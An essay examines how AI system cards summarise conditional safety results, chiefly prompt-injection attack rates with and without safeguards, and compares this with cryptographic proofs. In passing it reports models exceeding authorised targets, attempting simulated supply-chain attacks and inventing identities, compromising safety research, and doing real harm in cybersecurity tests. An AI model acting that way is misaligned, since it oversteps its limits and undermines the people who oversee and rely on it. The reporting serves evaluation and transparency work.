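Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a larger gap between the card and the launch announcement. The announcement included a test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The card also covers outside tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and invented identities. Socket says the announcement left those findings out. Socket sells protection against attacks on software suppliers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but readers can check its claim by comparing the two public documents.

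### Simula's critique of the Fable 5 card

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined how well a developer's summary matches its evidence. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release. The researchers reviewed the documents and didn't test the models.

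The researchers found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results in the Mythos 5 card, because these depend on Anthropic's internal tools, private methods, large computing budgets or configurations that the public API doesn't offer. They also found that the card has a reassuring summary but reports several declines in safety. Mythos 5 was worse than earlier models at resisting prompt injection and handling conversations about self-harm. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, it was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. The researchers consider this the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence shows.

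The card's summary supports part of this criticism. It says that Mythos 5 is broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in resisting attacks on agents, and that it achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against Mythos Preview, 29.7% against Mythos 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 falls between the other two models, but they differ fivefold and it is almost level with the weaker one. A reader who knew Mythos Preview and read only the summary wouldn't expect such a large increase in the browser rate.

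The criticism is less convincing on self-harm, because the summary mentions some declines there. Anthropic adds that it largely fixed them by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai, its own chat website. That remedy is also conditional, because a company that builds a chatbot on the API writes its own instructions and doesn't automatically get the improved ones.

Simula's sevenfold figure is also incomplete, because the article gives the ratio without the two rates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would mean something very different from a rise from 10% to 70%. Critics can make a system seem more dangerous than it is by leaving out such details, just as developers can make one seem safer.

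The researchers also objected to a background measure that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. They may have meant an early version of Anthropic's safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing AI models. Two days after release, Anthropic changed that safeguard to switch the user to an Opus model, and revised the card to match.

To check the Opus 5 card for fairness, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked whether the draft section on alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) misrepresented anything. Mythos 5 found no misrepresentation in the claims it checked, but reported that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later withdrew them. Anthropic then revised the section. This is more than most developers describe doing, but the reviewer is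 Anthropic's own product, and the review did not cover the prompt injection results.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after Fable 5's launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real one. Such a dispute can depend on what counts as a successful jailbreak, which short public claims seldom define.

Simula's researchers found declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 similar to those in Anthropic's. They credit Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about rival models and about test material that had leaked into training data.

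### A risk rating that changed

A rating such as "low risk" also depends on conditions, which are harder to spot when there is no number. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic assessed *alignment risk*, the risk of serious harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions, as very low. Summaries can err against the developer, as this card's did when it originally gave the rating as "low". Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25 to match the body of the card.

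A month later, Anthropic also rated the risk from Opus 5 as very low. This rating relied partly on the earlier very low rating for Fable 5, since Anthropic had found no new worrying properties in Opus 5.

Anthropic then disclosed incidents in which Claude models had taken harmful actions during cybersecurity evaluations. Its investigation identified two recurring problems. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic writes that its earlier cards had described milder forms of this behaviour. It gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks.

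The card for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. The earlier ratings relied on the assumption that behaviour in tests and monitored use was a good guide to behaviour elsewhere. When that assumption became less certain, Anthropic changed the rating and explained why, as it should with a conditional claim. But someone who reads only the July card for Opus 5 will find "very low" and the reference to Fable 5's rating, and will not learn that Anthropic has since become less certain.

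### Cryptography makes conditional claims too

The conditions aren't a fault in themselves. Cryptographers, who have some of the strongest guarantees in computing, nearly always state them conditionally. A typical proof shows that anyone who can break an encryption scheme can also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In its general form, the result is

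$$\varepsilon_{\text{scheme}}(t) \le L \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{problem}}(t').$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{scheme}}(t)$ is the highest success probability of any attacker with computing time $t$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{problem}}(t')$ is the highest probability of solving the hard problem in a slightly longer time $t'$. The factor $L$ measures how much the guarantee weakens in going from the problem to the scheme. If no one can solve the problem in the available time except with a tiny probability, no one can break the scheme either.

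Claims about the security of cryptographic products also mislead when they leave out their conditions. A security proof for a system based on factoring assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't have the key and sees only what the definition of security allows. A chip that takes slightly longer to process some keys than others can reveal its key through timing, so the product can fail even though the theorem is still true.

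Bank encryption also relies on a conditional security claim, but this only partly justifies accepting a conditional claim about a browser agent. The cryptographic theorem covers every attacker within the time limit, including those using methods nobody has thought of. Its main condition is one precise statement that thousands of products share and that mathematicians have spent decades trying to disprove. If someone found a fast way to factor large numbers, engineers would know which products to replace. They already know that a large enough quantum computer could do it, so they can prepare.

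The zero for Opus 5 covers only the attacks that Anthropic tried, and nobody can verify in advance that real attackers won't have better ones. The guarantees from CaMeL and FIDES are more like those of cryptography, because engineers can inspect most of what they depend on.

Another defence is that disclosing a result is better than disclosing nothing. VentureBeat compared four developers in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had published the worst-looking number, 31.5%, but also the most useful information. OpenAI gave one score for one kind of connection. Google said Gemini 3 was more resistant but gave no figure, although its researchers had published unflattering results for Gemini 2.5 the year before. Meta reported that its guards cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%, but this is a result for the guards on a public benchmark, not for a product. If customers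 avoided Anthropic because of the 31.5%, other developers would learn to publish less.

This is a strong argument for publishing conditional results, and the criticisms of Anthropic's cards are not evidence that its models are worse than those of developers who reveal little. But the argument gives little reason to leave conditions out of summaries. Once the developer has run the tests and published the table, adding "without safeguards, 3.7%" to the summary takes only three words.

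### How to write a sound claim

Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, accepts that no public document can include the whole record of a model's testing, but asks that readers be able to follow how the developer got from the result to the claim. That requires the document to show what the developer tested, what comparison it made, any threshold it used, which safeguards were on, how the attacker worked and what uncertainty remains. Samadi warns in particular that readers who see only a result with safeguards on may credit the model with safety that comes from the surrounding software.

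Samadi's main example is OpenAI's rating of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as a "medium" risk for persuasion. The model's text only marginally crossed the threshold from low to medium, and its voice was rated low. The short label made the model sound riskier than some of the evidence suggested.

A summary would be unreadable with every condition beside every number, so it should prioritize the conditions that change the result substantially and differ between readers. For Opus 4.8 in a browser, switching off the safeguards multiplied the attack success rate by 63, and only some customers have those safeguards. Letting the model reason first multiplied the rate by less than two. A summary should therefore give the safeguard setting with the headline figure, but it can leave the reasoning setting in the table.

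A sound claim puts the condition next to the number and gives readers a way to check whether it applies to them. It also gives the result when the condition fails. Anthropic's claim for Opus 5, that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with auto mode on, meets the first of these requirements. A better version would be:

> We tested Opus 5 in Claude Cowork against prompt injections in 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. With auto mode on, no attempt succeeded. With all safeguards off, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, and 11 environments had at least one successful attempt. You can see in your settings whether auto mode is on. We did not measure Cowork with only its standard probes. Professional testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, so attacks designed for Opus 5 with auto mode may succeed more often.

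Anthropic would have to confirm the last sentence, since the July card doesn't give the origin of the attacks, and check that the setting is as easy to find as claimed. A headline writer could shorten the paragraph to "Opus 5 blocks all browser attacks in test with strongest safeguards, 3.7% succeed without". That is still good news for Anthropic, and a customer building on the API would know which figure to ask about.

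Some tables in the Astra card already come close to this. OpenAI tested how often its models caused unintended harm in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy that tells them when to ask the user for approval. It labels the version with the policy as the default for users and reports both results. Astra's rate was 3.0% with the policy and 3.4% without it, so readers can see that its behaviour hardly depends on the policy. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate from 18.8% to 8.0%.

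Kaur's reporting template, with its exact counts and definition of a trial, would make such claims easier to check. But customers couldn't learn from the template alone whether they have the safeguard that the reported number depends on.

### What rules and institutes ask for

No common standard exists for measuring or reporting prompt injection, as VentureBeat found when it tried to compare the four developers. Existing rules mostly concern much larger harms. Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 refer to a compliance framework that describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. The company uses it to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act. An assistant that leaks one user's invoices does far less harm than a systemic risk would, so these rules may do little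 for a customer who wants to know how often attacks succeed without safeguards.

As Samadi explains, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *residual risk*, in its broader guidance on managing AI risk, as what remains after an organisation has treated a risk. NIST says that documenting this risk informs users about the harm they might still face. It also warns that people can oversimplify or game a metric, or use it outside its intended setting. For the browser test of Opus 5, this guidance would favour reporting the residual risk with the probes alone, because people use that configuration.

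Developers' own policies include some of the same requirements. Anthropic's policy requires regular risk reports that cover threats, safeguards, how well the safeguards work and the risk that remains. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before the company releases a model that crosses certain capability thresholds. Each company decides how much of the supporting evidence to include in a summary.

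Government institutes contribute mainly through testing. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI helped build the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic and OpenAI now report results on, so at least some figures from different companies come from related attacks. However, the two companies ran different versions of the benchmark, with different safeguards.

For now, a contract may help a customer more than regulation would. VentureBeat recommends asking each supplier for attack success rates with and without safeguards on the interface the customer will use, along with a description of the attacker. It also recommends getting written confirmation of which rate applies to the customer's installation, and testing that installation before it goes into service. The developer of the email assistant would need the rate for a model called through the API, reading messages from strangers, with the developer's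 own guard in front of it. No system card can contain that rate, because the model's supplier has never seen the guard.
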